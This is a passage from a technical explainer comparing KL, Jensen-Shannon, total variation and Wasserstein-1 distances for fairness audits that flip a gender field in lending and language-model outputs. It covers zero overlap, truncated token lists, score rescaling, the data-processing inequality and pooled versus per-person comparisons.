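| Even spread from 0 to 1; from 0.10 to 1.10 | infinite | 0.069 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Bell curves 0.01 apart, standard deviation 0.001 | 50 | 0.693 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Bell curves 0.01 apart, standard deviation 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

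The scores move by a hundredth of a point in the first row and across most of the scale in the second. KL, JS and TV each have the same value in both rows, and only W1 differs.

In the third row, the two ranges share nine tenths of their length, and the distributions are identical on that part. The remaining tenth of each range belongs to only one setting, so TV is 0.10 and JS is 0.10 × ln 2, the largest JS possible at that TV. Similarly, for any shift t between 0 and 1, TV and W1 are t and JS is t × ln 2. KL is infinite for all of these shifts, even one of 0.001.

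Bell curves never reach zero, so KL is finite in the last two rows, but its size depends on the shift relative to the spread. With a standard deviation of 0.001, the averages are ten standard deviations apart and KL is 10²/2 = 50. With a standard deviation of 0.1, they are a tenth of a standard deviation apart and KL is 0.005. The scores moved equally far in both cases, but the first KL is 10,000 times the second.

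### How overlap disappears in an audit

Language models rarely assign a token a probability of exactly zero. The softmax function computes each probability by taking the exponential of the token's score and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials. Exponentials are always positive, so the KL divergence between two complete next-token distributions is finite. Zeros usually appear when someone samples, rounds or truncates the output.

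Two distributions most often barely overlap because they are compared through samples. Two lists of scores with many decimal places will have almost no values in common, even if both come from the same distribution. TV computed directly from the lists is then about 1, and JS is about ln 2. Jiang and colleagues, who have to work from such samples, chose W1 partly for this reason.

Rounding can have the same effect. Gibbs and Su point out that TV between a discrete distribution and a continuous one is always 1. If an auditor compares scores rounded to three decimals with scores at full precision, TV can be 1 because of the rounding alone. The rounding moves each score by at most 0.0005, so it changes W1 by at most that much.

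A language model that always picks its most likely token gives a single outcome for each application. If changing the gender field flips one applicant's decision, that applicant's two distributions do not overlap at all, and KL is infinite. One such flip among thousands of applications makes the average KL infinite.

Binning the scores restores most of the overlap, but a bin can still be empty under one setting and occupied under the other, which makes KL infinite in at least one direction.

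### Infinite KL and the smoothing constant

An obvious way to estimate KL is to count how often each outcome occurs under each setting and put the resulting shares into the formula. *Estimation of KL Divergence* (2016) shows that this estimate has infinite bias. However large the samples, there is some chance that an outcome appears in the sample from P but not in the sample from Q. The estimate is then infinite, which makes its average over all possible samples infinite too.

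No estimator converges to the true KL for every pair of distributions. *Minimax Rate-Optimal Estimation of Divergences between Discrete Distributions* (2016) explains that a tiny change in a probability can change KL a great deal while hardly changing what an auditor observes. Suppose a lender approves 1% of applications with "man". With "woman", the chance of approval might be one in a million or one in a trillion. In 10,000 runs, the auditor will almost certainly see no approvals either way. The approval term of KL is 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.000001) = 0.09 in the first case and 0.23 in the second.

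The usual fix is to replace each zero with a small constant, or floor, but KL then depends on the floor's size. If one setting gives an outcome probability 0.01 and the other gives it zero, a floor of one in a million adds 0.09 to KL, and a floor of one in a trillion adds 0.23. Each further tenfold reduction in the floor adds another 0.023. Even the one-in-a-million floor adds more than the original lender's total KL of 0.0305, so an auditor could pass or fail a model by choosing the floor. Rabinowitz and colleagues avoided this choice by using JS.

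*Estimation of KL Divergence* adds a constant to the counts from Q, so the smallest probability Q can give an outcome depends on the number of runs. Suppose the auditor sees one approval in 100 runs with "man" and none in 100 runs with "woman". Adding a half to each of the three outcome counts for "woman" puts the chance of approval at about 0.5%, and the approval term of KL is 0.007. Adding one to each count puts it at about 1%, and the term is 0.0003. The result still depends on the constant, but the estimate no longer implies more knowledge of rare outcomes than 100 runs can give.

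Both papers get reliable estimates by assuming a limit on how many times likelier any outcome can be under P than under Q. The number of outputs the auditor needs from Q grows in proportion to that limit. If the limit is 100, the auditor needs, very roughly, 100 times as many outputs from Q as from P in the worst case, so taking equal samples is inefficient. The assumption also suits fairness audits poorly, because it rules out in advance a model that approves men and almost never approves women.

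Blurring the scores has the same weakness as a floor. An auditor can replace each score with a narrow bell curve, so that the two distributions overlap everywhere. For the first row of the table, where every score is 0.50 or 0.51, a blur of 0.001 gives a KL of 50 and a blur of 0.1 gives 0.005 (last two rows).

Sudjianto and Burakov prefer the population stability index (PSI) for monitoring whether a bank's applicants have changed. They accept some instability in exchange for sensitivity because missing a real change is worse there than a false alarm. In their income-bracket example, the bracket holds 10% of good borrowers. If its share of bad borrowers fell from 0.1% to 0.001%, its contribution to PSI would double from 0.46 to 0.92, while its contribution to JS would rise only from 0.032 to 0.035, which is about the most that 10% of one distribution can contribute.

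### Truncated lists of token probabilities

Many audits of language models use only the most likely next tokens, often because storing the rest takes a lot of space. In *Displacement Is Not Direction*, Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026) compared compressed versions of language models with the originals. One of the originals, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, has a vocabulary of 248,320 tokens, so a full distribution takes about 485 kilobytes for each position in a text, while the top 60 tokens take 480 bytes. They also argue that the rest of the vocabulary matters little, since a model almost never writes those tokens.

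*HALT* (2026), a method for detecting language models' factual errors, relies on a similar observation. Across 12 models, the 20 most likely tokens held between 95% and 99.7% of the total probability. If an auditor keeps only these tokens and rescales their probabilities to sum to 1, the TV distance between the truncated and full distributions equals the share dropped, which is 0.05 when the tokens hold 95% and 0.003 when they hold 99.7%. By the triangle inequality, truncating both settings' distributions can change the TV between them by up to 0.10 in the 95% case. That is as large as the effect of gender in the original lending example, although the two errors will often partly cancel.

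Whether KL is finite can depend on its direction. *A Mathematical Theory of Top-k Sparse Attention via Total Variation Distance* (2025) studies attention weights, which language models compute with softmax, as they do their output probabilities. KL from the full distribution to the truncated one is infinite, because the full one gives some probability to every item that the truncation removes. KL from the truncated distribution to the full one is finite and equals the negative natural logarithm of the share of probability kept, which is 0.051 when the truncation keeps 95%.

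When the auditor has two truncated lists, a token can appear on only one of them, which again makes KL infinite. Nikolić and colleagues set the log-probability of a missing token to −10, a probability of about one in 22,000. A token with a probability of 0.01 on the original model's list then adds 0.054 to the KL if it is missing from the compressed model's list. They prefer this to ignoring the token because ignoring it would hide cases where compression had moved probability to tokens outside the original's list.

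However, the floor creates a jump at the end of the list. Suppose a token is last on one list with a probability of 0.010 and just misses the other with a probability of 0.009. Its term in the full KL would be about 0.001, but the floor makes it about 50 times as large. This may not matter for ranking models. Across 28 compressed versions of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the correlation between KL and benchmark scores was −0.73 with lists of either 20 or 60 tokens. The jump is more of a problem for an auditor who compares one KL value with a fixed tolerance.

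JS needs no floor. *I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly* (2026) uses it to track how a model's next-token distribution changes from one step of its reasoning to the next, without changing any input feature. The calculation covers every token on either list and treats a token missing from one list as having zero probability there. A missing token with a probability of 0.01 adds at most 0.01 × ½ ln 2 = 0.0035. This is far less than the token can add to KL, but nearly half the original lender's JS of 0.0078, so even with JS the auditor should use the longest list available.

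### Distances that stop growing

*Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) gives the best-known example of how the four measures behave without overlap. One distribution is uniform along a vertical line of length 1, and the other is uniform along a parallel line of the same length at a horizontal distance θ. Unless θ is zero, the lines share no points, so KL is infinite, JS is ln 2 and TV is 1, while W1 is θ. As the lines approach each other, W1 shrinks steadily, but the other three keep these values until the lines meet, then jump to zero.

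The paper's formula for JS leaves out the two factors of 1/2, which would make the maximum 2 ln 2. But the paper reports ln 2 for the parallel lines, which fits the usual definition.

A generator, a network trained to produce realistic images, improves through small changes that bring its images closer to real ones. A measure stuck at its maximum doesn't indicate which changes would do that. Arjovsky and colleagues demonstrated this with two bell curves that barely overlapped. A standard discriminator, a network trained to distinguish real examples from generated ones, soon separated the curves almost perfectly. Its output became flat, so it no longer indicated how to change the generator. A network trained to estimate W1 gave a usable slope everywhere.

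A developer trying to reduce a gender gap has the same problem. Suppose the first version of a model scores every man 0.90 and every woman 0.10, the second scores them 0.60 and 0.40, and the third 0.51 and 0.50. TV is 1 and JS is ln 2 for all three versions, so neither reflects the progress, while W1 falls from 0.80 to 0.20 to 0.01.

Shanbhag, Ghosh and Rubin (2021), in *Unified Shapley Framework to Explain Prediction Drift*, require that a measure of the difference between two sets of model predictions, such as those for two days or two groups of people, change whenever any score in either set changes. JS does not meet this requirement. When two distributions do not overlap, JS is at its maximum, which is 1 with the base-2 logarithms they use, and it stays at 1 if one distribution moves further away.

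They argue that W1 passes because it averages the gaps between the sorted scores, so every score contributes. A small exception is that W1 does not change when a gap reverses direction but stays the same size. For example, if a score of 0.50 in one set is paired with a score in the other that moves from 0.49 to 0.51, the gap is 0.01 before and after.

Arjovsky and colleagues also prove a ranking of the measures for outcomes on a bounded scale. If the KL between a changing distribution and a fixed one shrinks to zero, JS and TV do too. If JS or TV shrinks to zero, so does the other, and so does W1. The reverse doesn't hold, as the parallel lines show. An auditor who finds a very small KL can therefore expect the other three measures to be small too, but a very small W1 doesn't rule out large values of the others.

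### When the extreme value is the right answer

An extreme value can describe the model accurately. Suppose a system assigns each visitor to one of several marketing groups that have no natural order, and it puts every visitor in one group when the gender field is "man" and in another when it is "woman". The gender field then completely determines the group, and the two output distributions could not differ more, so a TV of 1 and a JS of ln 2 are correct.

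Gibbs and Su give a pair of limits that show when W1 agrees. For a finite set of outcomes,

d_min × TV ≤ W1 ≤ d_max × TV

where d_min and d_max are the smallest and largest distances between two different outcomes. If all labels are one unit apart, both limits equal TV, which is why W1 then equals it. For the lender's scores of 0, 0.5 and 1, W1 lies between half of TV and TV, so the two can't disagree by much. If scores have two decimals, however, W1 can be as small as a hundredth of TV, as it is when every score moves from 0.50 to 0.51. Large disagreements between the two therefore need a scale on which some outcomes are much closer together than others.

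An infinite KL can be accurate too. The applicant with a weak file has a 5% chance of approval with "man". Suppose the chance with "woman" is exactly zero. An auditor who sees one approval then knows that the field was "man", so she can answer "man" if there is at least one approval and "woman" otherwise. With 59 outputs, this rule mistakes "man" for "woman" less than 5% of the time and never makes the opposite mistake. In Stein's lemma, KL is the exponential rate at which the probability of that opposite mistake shrinks as outputs accumulate, so a probability that reaches exactly zero after finitely many outputs corresponds to an infinite KL.

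This reading holds only if the true probability is zero. An auditor can be sure of that if they can read the model's probabilities or know that a rule in the software forbids the outcome. If they only saw no approvals in a sample, approval may still be possible, and they should report the counts instead of an infinite distance.

Even for numerical scores, TV can reveal a potential problem that W1 misses. In the earlier example, every score fell from 1 to 0.99, so W1 was only 0.01, but TV was 1 because a single cut-off could separate the two settings completely.

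### Models with different labels

A feature intervention runs one model under two settings, so both distributions use the same labels. The labels may differ when an auditor compares two models, such as a lender's old system and its replacement. Suppose the old model rejects 30% of applications, sends 30% to review and approves 40%. The new model has no review option. It rejects 40%, offers a small loan to 30% and a large loan to 30%.

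The auditor can list every label that either model uses and give each model a probability of zero for the labels it lacks, as with truncated token lists. Alternatively, she can first merge the two loan sizes into "approval":

| Measure | All labels separate | Loan sizes merged |
|---|---|---|
| KL, old model first | infinite | infinite |
| KL, new model first | infinite | 0.358 |
| JS | 0.454 | 0.118 |
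| TV | 0.70 | 0.30 |

With separate labels, rejection is the only outcome the models share, so most of the distance reflects the change of vocabulary. Merging equivalent labels removes that part of the distance and can never increase KL, JS or TV. KL with the old model as the first argument stays infinite because the new model never uses review. Smoothing would make little sense, since it would give probability to an option the new model doesn't have.

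W1 can compare the two models directly once every label has a score. With scores of 0 for rejection, 0.5 for review and 1 for either loan, W1 is 0.15. If a small loan scores 0.8 instead, W1 is 0.13. Like merging, scoring the labels requires a judgement about what they mean, but the effect of a different judgement is easy to calculate.

To find out whether the new model treats men and women more equally, the auditor can change the gender field in each model's inputs, measure the distance between that model's outputs before and after the change, and compare the two distances. She does not need to compare the models' outputs with each other. TV and JS have the same range whatever the labels, but a model with finer labels can have a larger distance merely because its outputs record more detail. To make the comparison fair, she can merge the new model's labels to match the old ones. She can then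 repeat the calculation with the loan sizes separate to see what the old labels would have hidden.

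## Whether the units of the score should count

A model that predicts repayment can report a probability or log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability divided by one minus the probability. The Wasserstein-1 distance (W1) depends on which one the auditor uses. Suppose that changing the gender field from "woman" to "man" raises one applicant's score from 0.50 to 0.60 and another's from 0.01 to 0.05. The first applicant's change is larger in probability (0.10 against 0.04), but the second's is larger in log-odds (about 1.65 against 0.41).

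| Change | Size in probability | Size in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 to 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| 0.01 to 0.05 | 0.04 | 1.65 |

A change in score from 0.50 to 0.60 is two and a half times as large as a change from 0.01 to 0.05 when measured in probability, but only about a quarter as large in log-odds. Both scales put applicants in the same order, so a lender that converts its cut-off along with the scores makes the same decisions on either. KL, JS and TV have the same value on both scales. Researchers disagree about whether a fairness measure should be unaffected by the choice of scale.

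### Two opposite requirements

In *Wasserstein-based fairness interpretability framework for machine learning models*, Miroshnikov and colleagues require a measure to respond to the size of differences. If everyone in one group earns the same income and everyone in another earns slightly more, the distance should shrink to zero as the difference does. The distance should also change when the scale is stretched. W1 meets both requirements, and doubling every income doubles it. They prove that any continuous, strictly increasing rescaling other than adding a constant can change a Wasserstein distance.

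Becker, Dumitrasc and Broelemann (2024), in *Standardized Interpretable Fairness Measures for Continuous Risk Scores*, require instead that a measure of bias not depend on the score's units. They work at SCHUFA, a German credit bureau that supplies scores to other companies. A logistic regression, a common type of credit model, computes log-odds and then converts them into probabilities. Becker and colleagues argue that whoever uses the scores would adapt to either version and treat people the same way, so the measured bias should be the same for both.

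Han, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Retiring ΔDP*, also require that no reversible transformation of the scores should change the measure. They propose two measures, one equal to twice the TV distance and the other equal to W1. They prove that the TV measure meets this requirement. The W1 measure does not, and they prove only that it changes continuously with the predictions.

Their experiments show how much W1 and TV can differ. They trained neural networks to predict income on the Adult dataset, a standard benchmark of US census data, and compared the scores of racial groups without changing a feature. A training penalty against bias cut W1 from 0.200 to 0.108, but TV fell only from 0.323 to 0.311 (their figures, halved to fit the usual scale). The groups' scores had moved much closer together but were almost as easy to tell apart as before. On another income dataset, though, the same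 kind of penalty cut both measures for gender by at least 75%.

Both camps agree that the distance is zero exactly when the groups' score distributions are identical. Charpentier and colleagues prove this for the Wasserstein-2 distance, and rescaling the scores cannot make identical distributions differ.

### Hiding bias by stretching the scale

Becker and colleagues warn that a firm could stretch the parts of its scale where the groups differ little and shrink the parts where they differ a lot. Suppose changing "man" to "woman" lowers the scores of a fifth of applicants from 0.65 to 0.35. All other applicants score below 0.35 or above 0.65, and the change doesn't affect their scores. W1 is 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.06. The firm then squeezes the range from 0.35 to 0.65 into the range from 0.49 to 0.51 and stretches the rest of the scale to fill the space. W1 falls to 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.004, so the model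 would pass an audit with a tolerance of 0.01. With a cut-off of 0.50, the lender makes the same decisions as before, and approval rates still differ by 20 percentage points.

A formula shows what the firm has done. If T is a smooth, strictly increasing rescaling with slope T′(t), then

W1 after rescaling = ∫ |F(t) − G(t)| T′(t) dt

|F(t) − G(t)| is the approval gap at cut-off t. Plain W1 gives the gap at every cut-off the same weight, and rescaling changes the weights. The firm in the example gave the cut-offs with a 20-point gap a fifteenth of their former weight. Converting probabilities into log-odds gives a cut-off of 0.01 about 25 times the weight of a cut-off of 0.50.

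TV between the exact distributions stays at 0.20 however the firm rescales the scores, but an estimate from binned scores may change. With five bins of equal width, the scores 0.35 and 0.65 fall into different bins. After the squeeze, both fall into the middle bin, and the estimated TV drops to zero. An auditor can prevent this by choosing bins that hold equal shares of applicants, because the edges of those bins move with the scores.

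Jiang and colleagues adjust each group's scores with a separate map, which changes how people in different groups rank against each other. Their method is therefore not quite a transformation of this kind, although Becker and colleagues describe it as an earlier proposal of one. On the Adult dataset, Jiang and colleagues added up the gaps between four groups' rates of positive predictions and the overall rate, at a cut-off of 0.5. Their adjustment cut this sum from 0.413 to 0.013 and raised the error rate from 14.2% to 17.4%. A single increasing map for everyone, with the cut-off moved to match, would have changed neither the sum nor the error rate.

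### Replacing scores with ranks

The remedy that Becker and colleagues propose is to replace each score with its rank, the share of all scores in the pooled data that lie below it, and compute W1 on the ranks. The result is the average approval gap when the cut-off is the score of a randomly chosen person:

rank-based W1 = E |Pr(X > S) − Pr(Y > S)|

X and Y are scores under the two settings, and S is a score drawn from the pool. An increasing transformation changes X, Y and S together, so the result stays the same.

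For the original lender, the pool's rejection, review and approval shares are 0.25, 0.30 and 0.45, so their ranks are 0, 0.25 and 0.55. Moving 0.1 of the probability from approval to rejection gives a rank-based W1 of 0.055. Franks and Miroshnikov show that, with tied scores, W1 on the ranks equals the average gap only if a rank counts the scores strictly below a person's own. If it also counted equal scores, the lender's W1 would be 0.075.

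Ranking discards the size of the difference between scores. If every "man" score is 0.51 and every "woman" score is 0.50, the rank-based W1 is 0.5, the same as if the scores were 0.90 and 0.10. The auditor can recover some of this information by ranking both sets of scores against a fixed population, such as last year's applicants. The difference between 0.50 and 0.51 then equals the share of past applicants who scored between the two.

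A small shift in scores can also become a large shift in ranks when scores are crowded together. Suppose the "man" scores are spread evenly between 0.955 and 0.965 and the "woman" scores between 0.950 and 0.960. W1 is only 0.005, but the rank-based W1 is 0.375, out of a maximum of 0.5 when no scores tie. The shift hardly matters if the score sets an interest rate, but if the lender approves the top half of the pooled files, it approves 75% of the "man" files and 25% of the "woman" files.

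### What changed in Becker and colleagues' experiments

Becker and colleagues computed both versions of W1 on public datasets. They compared men with women, or Black with white defendants, among people with the same actual outcome, and did not change any feature. On the Adult dataset, they trained three models to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year:

| Model | High earners, W1 on scores | High earners, W1 on ranks | Other people, W1 on scores | Other people, W1 on ranks |
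|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.161 | 0.107 | 0.118 | 0.164 |
| Logistic regression without the sex field | 0.104 | 0.069 | 0.098 | 0.121 |
| XGBoost (a decision-tree method) | 0.087 | 0.057 | 0.101 | 0.143 |

For the full logistic regression, an auditor who wanted to know which income group the model treats less equally would get opposite answers from scores and ranks. The gap between men and women is larger among high earners when measured on scores, but larger among everyone else when measured on ranks. Most people in the data earn less than $50,000 and have low scores, so ranks give more weight to cut-offs in the crowded lower part of the scale.

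The three models rank in the same order with either measure. XGBoost has the smallest gap among high earners, and the logistic regression without the sex field has the smallest among everyone else. Removing the sex field cuts the gap among high earners by about 35% on both scales. In this experiment, the choice between scores and ranks affected where the bias appeared but not which model to choose.

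For COMPAS, using scores or ranks makes little difference. Among people who did not reoffend, the gap between Black and white defendants is 0.152 on scores and 0.161 on ranks. Becker and colleagues used COMPAS decile scores, which number the tenths of a population from 1 to 10, so the scores were already close to ranks.

### The data-processing inequality

KL, JS and TV do not depend on the scale because of a theorem known as the data-processing inequality. Consider any later step that turns the model's output into something else, such as a decision, a price or a rescaled score. The step may involve chance, but it must work the same way under both settings. If it turns P into P′ and Q into Q′, then

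D(P′, Q′) ≤ D(P, Q)

where D is KL, JS, TV or any other f-divergence.

The guessing game shows why this holds for TV. Someone who sees only the result of the later step cannot guess the gender setting better than a colleague who sees the output, because the colleague could carry out the step herself. For KL, the proof applies the chain rule to the output and the result together. Their joint KL equals KL(P, Q), because the step is the same for both distributions, and it also equals KL(P′, Q′) plus a term that cannot be negative. KL(P′, Q′) therefore cannot exceed KL(P, Q). JS follows from KL, because the step turns the mixture of P and Q into the mixture of P′ and Q′.

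Suppose the lender's reviewers approve 80% of the files they receive and do not know the applicant's gender. Approval rates become 74% with "man" and 64% with "woman". KL falls from 0.0305 to 0.0228 and JS from 0.0078 to 0.0059, while TV stays at 0.10.

Converting probabilities into log-odds cannot increase the Kullback-Leibler, Jensen-Shannon or total variation distance between two score distributions, and neither can converting them back, so the distance stays the same. The same reasoning covers any one-to-one relabelling of the scores, even one that scrambles their order.

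The inequality gives an auditor a guarantee about uses she cannot foresee. If TV is 0.10, the probability of any later decision that depends only on the model's output can differ between the settings by at most 10 percentage points, whatever cut-offs, score bands or reviewers the lender adds. KL and JS give similar limits through the bounds in the earlier sections. The guarantee fails if gender also affects a later step directly, for example because a reviewer reads the applicant's first name. A large TV shows only that some policy could treat applicants differently, not that the lender's actual policy does.

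### When W1 limits later decisions

W1 has this protection only when the later step does not stretch distances, but a cut-off does stretch them. In the earlier example, a cut-off of 0.60 turned a W1 of 0.001 between the scores into a gap of 5 percentage points in approvals.

If a step applied to the scores multiplies the distance between any two scores by at most L, it multiplies W1 by at most L. Suppose a lender's interest rate changes by at most 0.1 percentage points for each 0.01 of score. If the W1 between two score distributions is 0.03, their average rates differ by at most 0.3 percentage points. TV is much less informative, because it could be 1 for the same distributions, and a TV of 1 only limits the difference in average rates to the lender's full range of rates.

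Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory*, use a similar bound to judge whether a model exaggerates a real difference between groups. They allow a gap in the model's yes-or-no decisions up to

ρ × W1

where W1 compares the groups on the trait that the model should predict, and ρ is the steepest rate at which the chance of a favourable decision changes with that trait. Changing the units does not affect the limit. If the trait's numbers become 100 times as large, W1 grows a hundredfold and ρ shrinks by the same factor.

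The same inequality applies to an auditor's scores. If the chance of approval rises evenly from 0 at a score of 0.4 to 1 at a score of 0.6, ρ is 5, and a W1 of 0.02 limits the approval gap to 10 percentage points. Yeom and Tschantz point out that with a strict cut-off, ρ is infinite and the inequality puts no limit on the gap. They suggest replacing each value with the chance that it leads to a favourable decision, which makes ρ equal to 1. With a strict cut-off, every score then becomes 0 or 1, and W1 is the ordinary approval gap.

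### A rule by type of output

Yeom and Tschantz use TV for categories and the earth mover's distance (W1) for numbers, because only numbers have differences of a meaningful size. This rule works well for clear cases, such as marketing groups and interest rates.

Ordered categories do not fit either half, because TV ignores their order and W1 needs distances between them that nobody may be able to justify. For ordered categories,

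W1 = Σ dₖ |Fₖ − Gₖ|

where k runs over the boundaries between neighbouring categories, dₖ is the distance across a boundary, and Fₖ and Gₖ are the shares of outcomes below it. If the distances add up to 1, W1 is a weighted average of the gaps at the boundaries, so it must lie between the smallest gap and the largest.

An auditor can therefore report the range of possible W1 values instead of choosing the distances between outcomes. For the original lender, the gap is 0.10 at both boundaries, so W1 is 0.10 wherever review sits on the scale. When review and approval trade probabilities, the gaps are 0.10 and 0, so W1 can be anything from 0 to 0.10, depending on where review sits. The W1 of 0.05 in the earlier section came from placing review halfway along the scale.

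The rule can also mislead when the numbers are ranks. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, but a step from 1 to 2 need not mean the same change in risk as a step from 9 to 10.

### Prices, ranks and cut-offs

Miroshnikov and colleagues' income example and Becker and colleagues' log-odds example are both sound, but they concern different uses of a number. Doubling an income changes what a person can buy, whereas rewriting a probability as log-odds changes nothing for an applicant if the lender converts its cut-off too. The choice of measure depends on whether the score affects people directly, as a price does, or only through a ranking or cut-off.

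Suppose the yearly chance of a motor-insurance claim is 9% for men and 8% for women. If an insurer charged each group its expected cost and the average claim cost $5,000, men would pay $450 and women $400. Drivers understand a $50 difference, but not the corresponding difference of 0.13 in log-odds. If the insurer widened the gaps between its prices, drivers would pay different amounts, so the measure should change too. For prices, an auditor may also want to limit the largest gap. *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* (2026) describes a version of the Wasserstein distance that limits the gap at every rank, while W1 limits only the average gap.

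When the lender uses only a cut-off and has not yet chosen it, the case for raw units is weaker. W1 on probabilities treats every probability as an equally likely cut-off, and W1 on log-odds does the same for log-odds. There is little reason to assume either unless the lender chooses cut-offs that way. The rank-based version treats every approval rate as equally likely, which is more natural for a lender that can fund a fixed number of loans. Franks and Miroshnikov accept that ranks may be preferable when the question is about the order of applicants. Credit researchers still often use raw scores. *findr* (2026), for example, trains credit models with a penalty on W1 between the groups' scores.

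One formula can compare either average scores or decisions at a cut-off. *Wasserstein Projection Tests* (2024) checks whether two groups have the same average of tanh(kX), where X is a score whose cut-off is zero and tanh is an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1. When k is small, the curve is almost straight and the test compares average scores. When k is large, the curve is almost a step and the test compares decisions at the cut-off. With k = 0.1, raising a score from 1 to 2 changes tanh(kX) about five times as much as raising it from −0.1 to 0.1. With k = 10, raising a score from −0.1 to 0.1 changes tanh(kX) by 1.52 out of a possible 2, and raising it from 1 to 2 changes it by almost nothing.

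The choice is harder when people read the scores. Yeom and Tschantz note that judges may consider a risk score as one of many factors in sentencing. Becker and colleagues' argument depends on users adapting to a score's scale, which is plausible for a bank's software but less so for a judge who is used to reading 7 as high. If the developer stretched the scale, sentences might change even though the ranking of defendants stayed the same.

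An auditor who can observe the premium, interest rate or decision that results from a score can measure that instead and avoid the question of units. The W1 distance between premiums in dollars is the same whether the insurer stores its risk scores as probabilities or log-odds, and the insurer cannot lower it by rescaling the scores without changing what people pay.

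## Comparing whole populations or each person with themselves

A feature intervention gives the auditor two outputs for every person, one for each setting of the feature. She can pool everyone's "man" outputs into one distribution and everyone's "woman" outputs into another, and compare the two. Or she can compare each person's two outputs and then summarize the differences.

Suppose changing "man" to "woman" in loan applications raises half the applicants' scores from 0.4 to 0.6 and lowers the other half's from 0.6 to 0.4. With either word, half the scores are 0.4 and half are 0.6, so KL, JS, TV and W1 between the pooled distributions are all zero. Yet every score has changed by 0.2, and if the lender approves scores above 0.5, every decision has changed too. A study that compares a group of men with a group of women has only one output per person, so it cannot detect such changes.

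In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) had five language models assign emergency patients an urgency level from 1 to 5. They used 9,346 pairs of prompts built from hospital records, and the prompts in each pair differed only in the patient's gender and first name. Nemotron-3-Super gave the two prompts different levels in 43.8% of pairs, but the shares of women and men it placed in the two most urgent levels differed by only 0.7 percentage points.

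The contrast is partly an artefact, because the 43.8% counts any change of level, while the 0.7 points reflect only moves between level 2 and level 3. Nemotron's answers also vary from run to run. When Young and Matthews removed name, age and gender, which should make the two prompts in a pair identical, Nemotron still gave them different levels in 63.5% of pairs.

The direction of the changes is better evidence than their frequency. DeepSeek-V3.1 changed the urgency level in 12.0% of pairs, and in those pairs the woman got the less urgent level 2.15 times as often as the man. Without name, age and gender, the share of changed levels was almost the same (11.9%), but the ratio fell to 1.00. The model's group gap was 2.4 points, within the 5 points that Young and Matthews had set as acceptable, so a check of the groups alone would have passed it.

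### Couplings and two lower bounds

A coupling, as in the formula for W1, is a way of pairing draws from P with draws from Q, and many couplings fit the same two distributions. An intervention produces one of them by pairing each person's "man" output with that person's "woman" output.

W1 is the smallest average distance that any coupling can achieve, so the average distance under the person-by-person coupling cannot be smaller:

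E|X − Y| ≥ W1(P, Q)

The mean absolute change per person is at least W1. The two are equal if all the changes go in the same direction, because the mean absolute change is then the difference between the average scores, and W1 is never less than that difference.

TV gives a similar limit on the share of people whose output changes:

Pr(X ≠ Y) ≥ TV(P, Q)

The gap in approval rates is at most the share of people whose decision changes, because everyone else adds equally to both rates. The same holds for the gap in the probability of any other event, so it also holds for total variation, which is the largest such gap.

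If a lender approves 50% of applicants when they are described as men and 40% when the same applicants are described as women, at least 10% of decisions have changed. Up to 90% may have changed, if the lender approves 50% of the applicants only as men and another 40% only as women. A large pooled distance therefore shows that the feature affects many people or affects some strongly, but a small one does not rule out either.

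Some audits of language models report the two left-hand sides directly. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar, 2026) reports the counterfactual flip rate, which is the share of yes-or-no judgements that change, and the mean absolute score difference, which is the mean absolute change in a score. In the study, 18 models graded 3,000 real customer-service calls before and after changes to details such as the employee's name or past performance. Flip rates ranged from 5.4% to 13.0%. For any one change, the gap in pass rates cannot exceed the flip rate, but it can be far smaller.

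Data on men and women as groups doesn't show which man to compare with which woman. De Lara, González-Sanz and colleagues (2021) show in *Transport-based Counterfactual Models* that a causal model and an optimal-transport mapping are both ways of choosing this pairing, called a coupling. Pairing the groups' scores in sorted order gives the smallest average difference of any pairing, so the average effect on individuals may be larger.

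### Pooling never increases the distance

Let person i have output distributions Pᵢ and Qᵢ under the two settings, and let P and Q be their averages over n people, which are the pooled distributions. Then

D(P, Q) ≤ (1/n) Σ D(Pᵢ, Qᵢ)

where D is KL, JS, TV or W1. Mathematicians call this property joint convexity.

For KL, JS and TV, the data-processing inequality implies that the distance between the pooled outputs is at most the average of the individual distances. Suppose each record holds a person's identity and their output. The same people appear under both settings, so the distance between the two distributions of records is the average of the individual distances. Deleting the identities leaves the pooled outputs and cannot increase any of the three distances.

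W1 between the pooled distributions cannot be larger than the average of the individual W1 distances. Combining each person's optimal coupling gives a coupling of the pooled distributions whose expected distance equals that average, and W1 is the minimum expected distance over all couplings.

The table applies the inequality to a lender that only approves or rejects. Changing "man" to "woman" lowers the chance of approval from 0.7 to 0.3 for half the applicants and raises it from 0.3 to 0.5 for the others, so the pooled approval rate falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

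| Measure | Applicants who go from 0.7 to 0.3 | Applicants who go from 0.3 to 0.5 | Average of the two | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 0.339 | 0.082 | 0.211 | 0.020 |
| JS | 0.082 | 0.021 | 0.052 | 0.005 |
| TV | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| W1 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

Pooling cuts TV and W1 to a third of the average and KL and JS to about a tenth.

An auditor can also pool within subgroups, which gives a result between those from comparing whole populations and comparing each person with themselves. Álvarez ran the same 300 loan applicants through his two causal models, with and without a direct link from gender to credit risk. This experiment changes the model rather than the applicants' gender, but it also produces two decisions per person. His reported approval rates imply 193 approvals with the link and 166 without it, so the pooled TV is 0.09.

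Without the link, however, approvals rose from 23 to 42 among the 96 women and fell from 170 to 124 among the 204 men. The average TV for the two sexes, weighted by their numbers, is 0.217, which matches the share of applicants on whom the two models disagreed (65 of 300, or 21.7%). Splitting the applicants by sex accounted for every changed decision because all the changes within each sex went the same way.

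The Jensen-Shannon (JS) distance, the square root of JS divergence, can be larger between pooled distributions than the average distance per person. Suppose a change moves one visitor in 100 from one marketing group to another, and nobody else is in either group. The average JS distance per person is 0.008, but the JS distance between the pooled distributions is 0.083, ten times as large. An auditor who wants to compare pooled and individual results should therefore average the divergence across people before taking any square root.

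### One score, a table of probabilities or repeated answers

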